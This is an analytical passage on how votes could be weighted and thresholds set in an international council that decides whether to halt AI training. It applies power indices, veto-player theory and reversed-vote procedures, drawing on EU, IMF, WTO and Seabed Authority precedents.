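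The project's hardware might give the other founders more power than their votes. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches for the data centers, mainly to stop the United States from taking over the project. If each leader could use them independently, New Zealand could halt training without a vote. In the footnotes, the author acknowledges that the United States might not accept this and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. The author also reports having become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all.

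### Choosing the weights

The example council shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a finding needs two thirds of the weighted votes. The computing shares below follow the rough American and Chinese proportions that Pilz and colleagues measured, the population shares are those used above, and the other figures are invented. For funding, C and D contribute 15% each, E contributes 10%, and F and G contribute 5% each. For exposure to harm, the five other states have equal weights.

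| Measure | A | B | Other five | Who can block alone? | Can the other five outvote A and B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 75% | 15% | 10% | A | No |
| Population | 10% | 40% | 50% | B and C | No |
| Funding | 30% | 20% | 50% | Nobody | No |
| Exposure to harm | 12% | 12% | 76% | Nobody | Yes |

Allocating votes by computing power gives the most votes to the states that a halt would restrict most. With 75% of the votes, A could block any finding against its own companies and make one against B's without any other state's support. Aambø's comparison, described earlier, suggests that extra weight improves decisions only when it goes to the members that judge best. Defenders of this rule could argue that states with large data centers understand AI best, but A's interest in the result could outweigh its knowledge.

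States could also manipulate this measure. A could build data centers partly to gain votes, or refuse to export chips to B to reduce B's voting share. Members would have to decide whether a data center in G that belongs to a company in A counts for G or A, and whether old chips count as much as new ones. One advantage is that states would have a reason to declare their chips instead of hiding them, which would help inspectors, although states would also have a reason to exaggerate.

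Population is harder to manipulate, and governments already count it. Weighting votes by population would favor B and C in this example, whatever their technical knowledge, and A would have little reason to accept it. A double majority would reduce that imbalance, but as the EU example showed, it could still give a very populous state a veto unless blocking required several members.

Tying votes to funding gives states a reason to pay, and funding is easy to measure. But it also lets a rich state buy votes, either directly or by paying a poorer ally's contribution. Intelsat and the IMF both linked votes to money, but their members were investing or lending together, whereas an AI council would be judging some of its own members. Major powers will sometimes accept small shares. In the fusion energy project ITER, the United States and China each have 9.1% of the votes and Europe has 45.6%,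 according to Forethought. But ITER requires unanimity for its budget and many other matters, so a small share is much less of a disadvantage there than it would be in a council that could outvote them.

The strongest moral case is for weighting votes by exposure to harm, since people in every country could suffer if developers lost control of an AI system. But nobody knows how to measure exposure. C might cite its weak cyber defenses, and A might claim the greatest exposure because a dangerous system would probably first appear in its own data centers. Even simpler measures cause disputes. In talks with American officials in June 1964, Soviet delegates objected that Intelsat's weights counted telephone traffic but took little account of television, according to the US State Department. Intelsat also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as calls between Hawaii and the mainland, which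 increased the American share.

The weights chosen here for exposure produce the same results as giving each member one vote and requiring five votes, because any five members have enough weighted votes and no four do. A state's share of the votes can therefore poorly reflect its power.

A cap on each state's share of the votes, like Intelsat's later 40% limit, can prevent any one state from having a veto. Under a two-thirds rule, the cap could be no higher than one third. A and B could still block a finding together if their combined share exceeded one third. If they had equal shares, the other five could outvote them only if A and B had no more than 16.7% each, barely above the 14.3% they would get under equal voting. Under a simple majority of weighted votes, A and B could have just under 25% each, but all five of the others would have to agree to outvote them.

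## Measuring who can pass and who can block a finding

Between 1958 and 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of what is now the European Union, but it could never change a result. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and a decision needed twelve. The other five members' votes always totalled an even number, so if they fell short of twelve, they had at most ten, and Luxembourg could only raise that to eleven. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, use this case to show that the number of votes a member has is a poor measure of its power.

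A *power index* measures a member's power by counting how often their vote would change the result. Suppose the example council has 100 votes, of which A has 40, B has 25 and the other five members have 7 each.

### Counting swings

A member has a *swing* when the other yes votes fall short of the required majority and that member's votes would make up the difference. Seven members who each vote yes or no can vote in 2⁷ = 128 ways, and the table gives the total yes vote for each.

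| How many of the other five vote yes | Ways to choose them | Without A or B | With B only | With A only | With A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 32 | 47 | 72 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 39 | 54 | 79 |
| 3 | 10 | 21 | 46 | 61 | 86 |
| 4 | 5 | 28 | 53 | 68 | 93 |
| 5 | 1 | 35 | 60 | 75 | 100 |

Suppose a finding needs 51 votes. All 32 combinations that include both A and B can pass it. A without B needs at least two of the other five, which gives 10 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 26 combinations. B without A needs at least four of them, which gives 5 + 1 = 6. The other five cannot pass a finding by themselves, so 64 of the 128 combinations can pass one.

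If A votes yes, B's 25 votes carry the finding when at most one of the other five members also votes yes, because the total without B is then 40 or 47. There are 1 + 5 = 6 such cases. If A votes no, B can carry the finding only when four or five of the others vote yes, which gives another 6. B therefore has 12 swings, and the same method gives A 52. C has a swing when the total before its vote is between 44 and 50. That happens when A votes yes with one of the other four small members (47 votes) or B votes yes with three of them (46 votes). Each can happen in 4 ways, so C has 8 swings.

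| Votes required | What is enough to pass a finding | Winning combinations | A's swings | B's swings | Swings of each other member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | A and B; A and two others; or B and four others | 64 | 52 | 12 | 8 |
| 67 | A, B and one other; or A and four others | 37 | 37 | 25 | 5 |
| 76 | A, B and two others | 26 | 26 | 26 | 4 |

With 51 votes required, B has more than three times as many votes as C but only one and a half times as many swings. A gains a veto once the requirement reaches 61, because the other six members have only 60 votes. B gains a veto at 76, and from there on A and B have equal power, although A has 15 more votes.

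The 76-vote rule is also identical to the ordinary veto described earlier, since any four members that include A and B can pass a finding. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced one of the standard indices in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), where they warned that the mathematics of a voting system can hide a bias its drafters never intended.

### Two indices

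The *Banzhaf index* comes directly from the swings. If member *i* has η*ᵢ* swings in a council of *n* members, its absolute and normalised forms are

$$\beta'_i=\frac{\eta_i}{2^{\,n-1}}, \qquad \beta_i=\frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}$$

The absolute form is the probability that member *i* decides the result if every other member votes by coin toss. With 51 votes required, this is 52/64, or 0.81, for A. The normalised form turns the swings into shares that add up to 1. The index is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who published it in 1965, but the British scientist Lionel Penrose had worked out the absolute form in 1946.

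Only the absolute form can be used to compare rules. In a council of three equal members, each has a third of the power under both simple majority and unanimity. But as Felsenthal and Machover point out, the absolute figure is 1/2 under simple majority and 1/4 under unanimity, so each member is twice as likely to decide the result under simple majority.

The *Shapley–Shubik index* imagines that members join the yes side one at a time in random order. The member whose votes first reach the required majority is pivotal, and the index is the share of all possible orders in which a given member is pivotal:

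$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$$

The sum covers every group *S* of other members that *i* can swing, and *s* is the number of members in *S*. Seven members can line up in 5,040 orders. With 67 votes required, A's 37 swings break down by group size as follows.

| Members who voted yes before A | A's swings | Orders for each swing | Orders in which A is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48 | 240 |
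| 3 | 10 | 36 | 360 |
| 4 | 15 | 48 | 720 |
| 5 | 6 | 120 | 720 |
| 6 | 1 | 720 | 720 |

A is pivotal in 2,760 orders, or 54.8% of them. B is pivotal in 1,080 and each other member in 240.

| Measure | A | B | Each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 40% | 25% | 7% |
| Banzhaf, 51 votes required | 50.0% | 11.5% | 7.7% |
| Banzhaf, 67 votes required | 42.5% | 28.7% | 5.7% |
| Shapley–Shubik, 67 votes required | 54.8% | 21.4% | 4.8% |
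| Banzhaf, 76 votes required | 36.1% | 36.1% | 5.6% |

The two indices give different results for the 67-vote rule mainly because of the last row of A's count, where all six other members have already voted yes. That case is one of A's 37 swings in the Banzhaf index, but it makes up more than a quarter of A's total in the Shapley-Shubik index.

The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices also rest on different ideas of power. Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Shapley–Shubik index treats a vote as a contest for a fixed prize that the winners divide, while Penrose and Banzhaf were measuring influence over whether a proposal passes. A finding has no prize to divide, because the decision to stop training or let it continue affects every member, however it voted. The Banzhaf approach therefore suits an AI council better.

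### Passing and blocking

Neither index separates the power to pass a finding from the power to block one, and A cares much more about blocking. The sociologist James Coleman made this distinction in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968). If ω is the number of winning combinations, the three measures are

$$\text{power to act}=\frac{\omega}{2^n}, \qquad \text{power to prevent}_i=\frac{\eta_i}{\omega}, \qquad \text{power to initiate}_i=\frac{\eta_i}{2^n-\omega}$$

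The whole council's power to act is the share of all possible vote combinations that pass a finding. A member's power to prevent is the probability that switching its vote would defeat a finding that would otherwise pass, and its power to initiate is the probability that switching its vote would pass one that would otherwise fail.

| Votes required | Council's power to act | A: prevent / initiate | B: prevent / initiate | Each other: prevent / initiate |
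|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.500 | 0.813 / 0.813 | 0.188 / 0.188 | 0.125 / 0.125 |
| 67 | 0.289 | 1 / 0.407 | 0.676 / 0.275 | 0.135 / 0.055 |
| 76 | 0.203 | 1 / 0.255 | 1 / 0.255 | 0.154 / 0.039 |

*The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule* (Leech 2002) shows that the absolute Banzhaf index is the harmonic mean of a member's power to prevent action and its power to initiate action. With 76 votes required, A has a middling score of 0.41, which does not show that A can block any finding on its own.

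Raising the requirement from 51 to 76 cuts A's power to initiate by more than two thirds. John Maynard Keynes objected to this effect in 1943, when the United States wanted a four-fifths majority for major decisions at the future IMF. The United States expected to have about a third of the votes, enough to block such decisions alone. Keynes argued that the rule would limit America's power to get changes it wanted as much as it increased its power to block changes it didn't want. Leech agrees that the Americans were failing to maximise their power, but adds that they wanted a veto because they did not trust the new institutions.

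Keynes's argument is unlikely to persuade A. A lender may want to change the IMF's rules as often as it wants to defend them, but a state whose companies lead in AI has little use for the power to make findings except against a rival. If a finding requires 67 votes, A and four of the small members can make one against a company in B, but if it requires 76, A and all five small members have only 75. A would therefore have some reason to prefer 67, and B would have a strong reason to prefer 76.

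Coleman calculated that the UN Security Council's original rules left it almost unable to act and that adding members later made this slightly worse. At first, seven of its eleven members had to agree, including all five permanent ones, so only 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes, or 2.8%, could pass a decision. With nine of fifteen required, the figure is 2.6%. Both figures understate the real Security Council's ability to act, because a permanent member can abstain without blocking. Requiring unanimity in the example council would give it a power to act of 1/128, or less than 1%.

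At the other extreme is a rule that lets any one of the seven council members make a finding alone, just as anybody may raise a fire alarm. Leech uses the fire alarm example to argue that a required majority below one half can make sense, even though much of the literature on voting power rules it out. Under this rule, the power to act would be 127/128, and each member would have a power to initiate of 1 and a power to prevent of 1/127.

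The power to act is better for comparing rules than for predicting results, because it assumes that each member is as likely to vote no as yes. When a trigger is real, honest members with good evidence would mostly vote yes, as in the error rates calculated earlier, so the power to act doesn't measure the council's chance of recognising it.

### Choosing the required majority to match power to votes

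Even after states agree on how many votes each gets, a drafter can change how much power those votes carry by changing the required majority. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, tested this on the IMF's Board of Governors, where all 191 members have weighted votes. Petróczy used the normalised Banzhaf index to calculate every member's share of power for each required majority from 50% to 87%, and looked for the majority at which shares of power came closest to shares of votes.

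| Votes required at the IMF | US share of votes | US share of power | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.49% | 23.26% | About half |
| 58% | 16.49% | 16.93% | 26.16% |
| 85% | 16.49% | 2.90% | Very few |

Members' shares of power best matched their shares of votes when a decision needed 58% or 59% of the votes, depending on how Petróczy measured the gap. At 58%, no member's share of power differed from its share of votes by more than about 3% in relative terms. Power is much more lopsided at the usual 50%, where the United States has a larger share of power than of votes. Leech had found the same excess using members' 1999 votes. Raising the requirement to get the better match cuts the Board's power to act by almost half.

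In the 85% row, the United States, Japan, China and Germany each have 2.90% of the power, although only the United States has a veto at that majority. The shares are equal because the index assumes that each of the 191 members votes yes or no at random. Under that assumption, an 85% majority is extremely rare and almost always narrow, so nearly every combination that passes would fail without Japan's 6% of the votes. Real majorities at the IMF are often very large. If every other member votes yes, the United States can still block the decision, but Japan cannot. A drafter who looked only at the normalised index would miss the US veto, which is the most important fact about the rule.

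Applying Petróczy's method to the example council gives a required majority of 66 to 68 votes. On all three distance measures that Petróczy minimised, this range brings members' shares of power closest to their shares of the votes, with 42.5% of the power for A, 28.7% for B and 5.7% for each of the others. But A has a veto throughout the range. At the IMF, the best-matching majority gives nobody a veto, because the largest member has only a sixth of the votes. In a small council with one very large member, matching power to votes can produce a veto, so a drafter who wants to avoid one has to check for it separately.

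The match can also disappear when the votes change. Suppose the treaty requires 51 votes and recalculates members' weights each year. A then falls from 40 votes to 31, B falls from 25 to 24, and the other five members rise from 7 to 9 each. B has lost a vote, but its swings increase from 12 to 32, equal to A's. Petróczy reports that Fischer and Schotter proved in 1978 that no weighted system with at least seven voters is free of this paradox. A treaty that updates its weights automatically, as an AI treaty probably should, ought to require a recount of the swings after each update and let members adjust the required majority.

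### What the indices leave out

All these figures are calculated as if each member were equally likely to vote yes or no, regardless of the proposal or the member's allies. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, object that the indices either leave out what governments want or include it in ways that give unstable and misleading results. They add that no index can capture the strategic effects of procedure, especially the right to set the agenda. In an AI council, the member or expert body that decides when to hold a vote could have more influence than its number of swings suggests.

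Felsenthal and Machover reply that the indices are meant for evaluating rules, not predicting votes. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which is not meant to make people equally successful. Someone designing a constitution has to consider what power the rule itself gives each member, and so has to set aside what is known about the members' friendships and interests. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (2000), a response to the same debate, they call for a unified approach to the power a rule confers and the power members actually have. Coleman similarly held that an analysis of the rules cannot predict behavior by itself but is a useful input to a prediction.

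Felsenthal and Machover also argue that coin-toss voting is the best available long-term estimate, because nobody knows which issues will come up or who will side with whom. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) disagreed in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices in the European Union*, where they thought the assumption of equally likely outcomes was producing the results. One of Petróczy's own illustrations supports them. If one voter has 20% of the votes and 200 equal voters share the rest, a simple majority gives the large voter 97.7% of the power on the Banzhaf index and 24.9% on the Shapley–Shubik index. The Banzhaf figure is so high because 200 coin tosses nearly always split close to evenly, leaving the large voter to decide. The votes of 200 governments that rely on the same news would be correlated, so they would not split evenly so often.

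The long-term argument is also weaker for an AI council than for the EU. EU ministers vote on fisheries one month and banking the next, so ministers who oppose each other on one vote may be allies on another. An AI council would vote on the same question repeatedly, and everyone knows in advance which two members would lose most if it voted yes. The argument is somewhat stronger if the treaty is meant to last for decades, since other states may lead in AI by then.

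The calculation can also account for alliances. If A and B always vote together under the 51-vote rule, they act as a single voter with 65 votes, and the number of possible combinations falls to 64. The pair passes a finding whenever it votes yes and blocks one whenever it votes no, so it has a swing in all 32 combinations of the other five members' votes. Those five members, like Luxembourg, have no swings.

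| How A and B vote, 51 votes required | Chance that C's vote decides the result |
|---|---|
| Independently | 12.5% |
| Always together | 0 |
| Always on opposite sides | 25% |

If A and B always oppose each other, C has twice the power that the standard index shows. C decides the result when A has one other supporter among the small members, or when B has three. The 12.5% in the first row is the average of the other two rows and may not apply to any actual vote. With 67 votes required, C has a little power even when A and B always vote together, because they need one more member to reach 67. C's vote then matters only if A and B vote yes and the other four small members all vote no. This happens 3.1% of the time, whereas C's vote matters 7.8% of the time when A and B vote independently.

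A drafter should therefore calculate the swings for at least three cases, in which A and B are independent, allied or opposed. A rule that gives the other five some influence in each case is safer than one that looks fair only on average.

### Veto players

George Tsebelis's theory in *Veto Players* starts from what the participants want. A *veto player* is a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the existing policy, or status quo. Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or as their preferences move further apart. Any change must fall within the *winset*, the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If the winset is small, only small changes are possible, and if it is empty, nothing can change.

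Suppose the council must agree on the length of a halt, and the status quo is no halt. B wants two months, and the other five members, acting as a group, want six. Each side prefers a halt to no halt if the length is closer to its ideal than zero is, so B accepts anything under four months and the group accepts anything under twelve. If both must agree, the winset is every halt shorter than four months.

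If A is also a veto player, with an ideal of one month, A accepts only halts shorter than two months, so the winset shrinks by half. If A's ideal were two weeks, the limit would fall to one month, and if A wanted no halt, the winset would be empty. Adding a veto player never makes the winset larger, but it can leave it unchanged. For example, a new player who wanted three months would have no effect, because A and B already rule out every halt that player would reject.

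A finding is a yes-or-no question, so the veto players cannot compromise. They must choose between the status quo, which is continued training, and a finding with whatever halt the treaty attaches. A's ideal halt is one month. If the treaty attaches a twelve-month halt, A votes no whatever the evidence, because zero months is much closer to its ideal, and the winset is empty. With an automatic halt of one month, A would vote yes if it accepted the evidence. A drafter who has to give A a veto can therefore make findings more likely by attaching a short first halt and leaving any extension to a later decision, though a month may be too short to fix anything.

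Tsebelis calls a lack of change *policy stability*, a slightly misleading term for a deadlock over AI because the systems become more capable while the policy stays the same. A's preferences may also change. If a frightening incident moved A's ideal halt from one month to seven, A would prefer a twelve-month halt to none and would stop blocking. Under a veto, the finding therefore comes only when the most reluctant veto player is alarmed enough, however long ago the system reached the trigger.

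### Why major states will want to block alone

A proposal for controlling AI chips suggests why powerful states would resist a voting rule that gives nobody a veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with a built-in security processor that enforces agreed rules on what the chip may do. Updating the rules requires digital signatures. In the basic version, all of a small set of major states or blocs, called approvers, have to sign.

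Aarne and Petrie also consider letting member states vote, so that an update needs *k* of *n* votes. They worry that if a major state lacked enough votes to block an update, the others could adopt a rule that slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly by that state. The other states might do this because of an unrelated political quarrel, or to force a leading developer state to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie see no clear mechanism that would guarantee neutral rules, and expect major states to negotiate for enough votes to block updates alone.

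They give that number as *n* − *k*, but a state needs one more vote than that. If an update needs 67 of 100 votes, a state with 33 leaves the others exactly 67, enough to pass it. B, with 25 votes in the example council, would have to ask for nine more votes or for the required majority to be raised to 76.

Both concessions give B the same veto, but they affect the other members very differently. If B gets its nine votes from the five small members and the requirement stays at 67, A and B together have 74 votes. They can pass a finding by themselves, and either can block one. The five small members still have 26 votes between them, but none of them has a swing any more. If the council instead raises the requirement to 76, A and B need two of the five to join them, and each small member keeps its four swings. A drafter who has to concede a veto to B should therefore raise the required majority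 rather than transfer votes.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that requiring every approver's consent lets the most risk-tolerant approver block stricter rules, and that a larger group will usually include a more risk-tolerant approver. An approver could also stop everyone's training by withholding consent, because each set of rules expires after a period such as three months and the chips lock if it isn't renewed. To keep approvers from using this power as leverage, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the old rules. They also consider keeping the veto, reasoning that AI development affects everyone and should need the consent of all the major parties.

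They suggest that a major state might accept being outvoted if it does not know whether it will be the target or part of the majority, because the rule can restrain any single power. That uncertainty is hard to achieve here, because A and B already know that a halt would fall mainly on their own companies. It would be greater if states signed before anyone had a clear lead, or if the treaty took effect only after several years.

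## Letting a finding stand unless members reject it

A drafter who cannot take A's vote away can still weaken it by having members vote on whether to reject a finding instead of whether to approve it. Under a *reversed vote*, an expert body proposes a finding, which stands unless enough members vote to reject it. If the council does nothing, the halt goes ahead, so the finding's opponents have to build a coalition. On a council of seven, A needs only two allies to block a finding that requires five votes, but needs four to reject a proposed finding if rejection requires five.

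The Iran snapback used this method once, for sanctions on one country. Trade disputes provide a much longer record. For almost half a century, members had to vote to adopt a ruling, but since 1995 the same kind of ruling has stood unless they vote to reject it.

### Trade rulings that the loser could block

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governed most world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. When one member accused another of breaking the rules, a panel of delegates from neutral countries heard the case and wrote a report. The report became binding only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing state could block it. *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure* (Hudec, 1999) explains that a defendant could also veto the creation of the panel and any sanctions for ignoring its ruling.

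In April 1989, for example, the United States blocked for the third time a ruling that its procedure against patent-infringing imports treated foreign goods unfairly (Raghavan, 1989, *U.S. Again Blocks Panel Ruling on Section 337 Proceedings*). It stopped blocking the ruling that November, but many other reports were never adopted. A WTO database lists 136 reports, 96 as adopted and 41 as not adopted, with one counted in both groups. Members considered 28 of those 41 but did not adopt them.

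Hudec, who sat on several panels, thinks the veto did less damage than these numbers suggest. At the end of the 1980s the procedure still resolved more than 80% of cases. Governments felt pressure to comply even with rulings they had vetoed, because they wanted a working system for their own complaints. Once they had agreed to replace that system, the restraint disappeared, and losing states blocked 12 of the last 29 rulings, including six of the last nine. Hudec calls these "free" vetoes because a better procedure was coming.

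A finding against a company in A would probably resemble those last rulings more than the earlier ones. A trading nation expects to be the complainant in some later case, but A might face only one or two findings in the council's history, each with high stakes.

### Adoption unless everyone objects

As late as December 1988, governments chose to keep the loser's veto. By Hudec's account, they changed their minds within a year because a new American law expanded Section 301, under which the United States punished foreign trade practices on its own judgment. When other members protested, American officials replied that GATT's procedure was too slow and too easy to block. The other members offered to strengthen the procedure if the United States would use it for its complaints, and the United States accepted.

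The United States was thinking as a complainant, but it became the most frequent defendant. In *Litigating Rivalry*, Comerma (2026) reports 327 disputes brought against the United States, the EU, China and Russia between 1995 and September 2025, 165 of them against the United States. A might likewise accept a reversed vote if it worried more about B's laboratories than its own, and later regret it.

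Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, members adopt a panel's report unless a party appeals or they decide by consensus not to adopt it, a rule known as *reverse consensus*. That consensus must include the state that won the case, and no winner has ever agreed to reject a report. By mid-2003, members had adopted 89 reports, 77 of which found at least one violation.

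| Step | Time limit | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a panel | The second meeting with the request on its agenda | Consensus against |
| Choosing panelists | 20 days, after which either side can ask the Director-General to choose | Neither side alone |
| Writing the report | Normally six months, and nine at most from the panel's creation | The complainant can suspend work |
| Adopting the report | 60 days | An appeal, or consensus against |
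| Deciding an appeal | Normally 60 days, and 90 at most | No member's vote |
| Adopting the appeal ruling | 30 days | Consensus against |

A defendant can therefore delay a panel only once. On November 24, 2026, the United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel on duties of 25% and 12.5% imposed after two Section 301 investigations. If Brazil asks again, the members must create the panel unless Brazil itself agrees not to. The two sides can still agree to a delay. At the same meeting, China and Türkiye obtained more time before the members considered a July ruling on electric vehicles, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

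States used the new procedure more often than the old one. Hudec counted complaints against 98 government measures in the new procedure's first 3.3 years, or nearly 30 a year, compared with about 16 a year in the early 1990s. The 1995 agreements also covered new subjects such as services and intellectual property, so the reversed vote explains only part of the rise.

### Judges who still needed consensus

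The 1995 rules added a court of appeal, the Appellate Body. It has seven seats with four-year terms, and three judges hear each case. Its rulings stand unless members agree by consensus to reject them, but appointing its judges also takes consensus, so any one member could empty the court by blocking replacements as terms end.

The United States blocked the appointment of new judges, as Pan (2025) describes in *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body*. Other members first proposed filling the vacancies in November 2017. Two of the last three judges' terms ended in December 2019, leaving too few to hear a case, and the final term ended in November 2020.

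An appeal suspends the adoption of a panel's report. Because there is nobody to hear appeals, a losing state can block a ruling indefinitely by filing one, which gives it back the veto it lost in 1995. Appeals in 25 disputes were pending at the end of 2022, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), and Pan counted 31 two years later. In early 2026 a panel upheld Chinese complaints about American tax credits. The Third World Network, a research and advocacy group, reported that the United States appealed, although it will not agree to appoint judges to hear appeals.

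American officials argue that the judges created obligations that members had never accepted, and have listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The US government's trade office also accuses the court of routinely missing its 90-day deadline. Some other members share parts of this criticism. Defenders blame scarce resources and vague treaty texts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*.

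Whoever is right about the judges, the rules gave a dissatisfied state few other ways to respond. It could not stop a ruling under reverse consensus. Members could have corrected the court by adopting their own interpretations of the agreements by a three-quarters vote, but in 30 years they have never done so. An AI treaty that makes findings hard to reject should give members a usable way to correct the experts, such as a majority vote to revise the test for future systems.

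On November 24, 2026, Colombia asked for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, to begin filling the seats, and the United States again refused. The WTO's General Council ended a two-day meeting in October without any decision on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. That month Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) found that the talks had produced many ideas but had little prospect of agreement. One idea under discussion is to make panel reports final, which would remove the appeal that now blocks them.

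Panels, however, still work. Members filed 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). If the parties cannot agree on panelists, the Director-General appoints them. The panels and the court were created under the same treaty and faced the same hostile member, but only the court needed that member's consent to fill its seats. Like the Iran panel that never got its members, the court shows that a rule letting findings stand unless members reject them also needs an appointment process that objecting members cannot block. Members can still obstruct the choice of Director-General, which also requires consensus, and the United States held up the current one's appointment for several months.

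A reversed vote also depends on a meeting taking place. *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) describes how the United States stopped Venezuela from getting a panel by blocking the meeting's agenda, which members adopt by ordinary consensus. Van den Bossche, a former chair of the Appellate Body, calls this an abuse. An AI treaty can prevent it by starting the period for rejection when the experts deliver their report and letting the finding take effect when that period ends, even if the council has not met.

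Since April 2020, some WTO members have sent their appeals to a substitute arbitration system. At the end of 2024 it had 54 members, including the 27 EU states but not the United States. States that trade mainly with one another can gain from such an arrangement, but a council that wants to halt training in A would gain very little if A stayed out.

### Milder reversals in the EU and the Seabed Authority

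Reverse consensus leaves members almost no power to correct a mistake. Under a *reverse qualified majority*, a proposal stands unless a qualified majority votes it down. The EU adopted this rule in 2011 for penalties on euro countries that break its budget rules. In 2003, France and Germany had gathered enough support to stop the EU from taking the next step against their own deficits.

Under Regulation 1173/2011, a fine recommended by the European Commission, the EU's executive, takes effect unless the Council rejects it by qualified majority within ten days. Previously, governments that supported a country could block a fine if they represented a little over 35% of the population. To reject one now, they must represent 65% and include most of the governments. The regulation reverses the vote only on penalties. Deciding that a deficit is excessive still requires an ordinary qualified majority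 under the EU treaties, although most euro countries promised in a separate 2012 treaty to support the Commission unless a qualified majority opposed it.

The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. In July 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits, which exposed both to fines of up to 0.2% of national income. The Commission recommended fines of zero, and the Council let that stand. Earlier that year the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had explained its leniency toward French deficits by saying that France was France. Before 2011 the Commission could propose a harsh penalty and expect governments to soften it, but under the new rule its proposal would probably take effect and the Commission would be blamed. The experts on an AI council might hesitate in the same way before proposing a finding against A.

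The International Seabed Authority uses a reversed vote for mining plans, which are first reviewed by its Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council approves the plan unless two thirds of the members voting, including a majority in each of its four chambers, reject it. The plan also passes if the Council takes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days. This procedure comes from a 1994 agreement that revised the seabed part of the law of the sea.

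A plan needs far fewer supporters if the experts recommend it. If all 36 Council members vote, rejecting a recommended plan takes at least 24 votes, so 13 supporters are always enough for it to pass. Without the recommendation, the same plan would need 24 votes in favor. Rejection also requires a majority in every chamber, and three of the four chambers have only four members each. If two investor states support a recommended plan, their chamber has no majority against it, so the plan passes even if the other 34 members vote to reject it.

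The seabed rule also shows that requiring votes to block a decision, rather than to approve it, does not necessarily make a treaty more cautious. It lets mining start by default, and an AI treaty could use the same wording to let a training run start unless two thirds of the council objected, which would suit A and B very well.

The EU's AI Act lets a change to an AI threshold stand unless legislators reject it. The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can change that threshold through a *delegated act*, a rule it makes under powers the law gives it. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. Parliament needs a majority of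 all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, so a member's absence helps the Commission.

| Decision | Who proposes it | Who can stop it | Time to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO panel ruling | The panel | All members together, including the winner | 60 days |
| EU deficit fine | The Commission | A qualified majority of the Council | 10 days |
| Seabed mining plan | The expert commission | Two thirds of the Council, with a majority in every chamber | Normally 60 days |
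| AI Act threshold | The Commission | A majority of Parliament's members, or a qualified majority of the Council | 3 months, or 6 if extended |

Under the AI Act, the Commission can itself designate a model as having systemic risk, including after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The company can contest the designation, but states do not vote on it, so they cannot reject it as they could under this procedure. Governments accepted this partly because a designation leads to duties such as testing and incident reporting, and does not stop training.

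### The example council under a reversed vote

Suppose an expert body has proposed a finding to the council of seven. A and B always vote to reject it. The other five judge the evidence and are each right 80% of the time. If five votes are needed to overturn the finding, A and B need three of the other five. When the finding is true, each of those five rejects it by mistake with probability 0.2, so the probability that at least three do is

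$$\binom{5}{3}(0.2)^3(0.8)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5=0.058$$

Suppose five members vote independently and each has a 0.2 probability of being wrong. Under majority rule, the probability of rejecting a true finding is 0.058, and so is the probability of accepting a false one. Under reverse consensus, a finding stands unless all five members reject it. This lowers the probability of rejecting a true finding to 0.0003 but raises the probability of letting a false one stand to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.672.

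The second pair of columns covers the case where A and B are rivals and B always accepts a finding against A.

| Votes needed to reject | A and B reject: true findings that fall | A and B reject: false findings that stand | Only A always rejects: true findings that fall | Only A always rejects: false findings that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26.3% | 0.7% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.7% | 26.3% |
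| 6 | 0.7% | 26.3% | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 67.2% | 0% | 100% |

The last row works the way a WTO dispute does. B gains from the finding and will never vote against it, so the council adopts whatever the experts propose.

If everyone votes, a reversed vote is arithmetically the same as an ordinary vote with a lower requirement. A finding that stands unless five of seven members reject it needs three supporters. This is the three-vote rule discussed earlier, which can suit a council where A and B always vote no but is hard to defend openly. The same rule could be easier to accept if it is described as "five of seven may overturn the experts."

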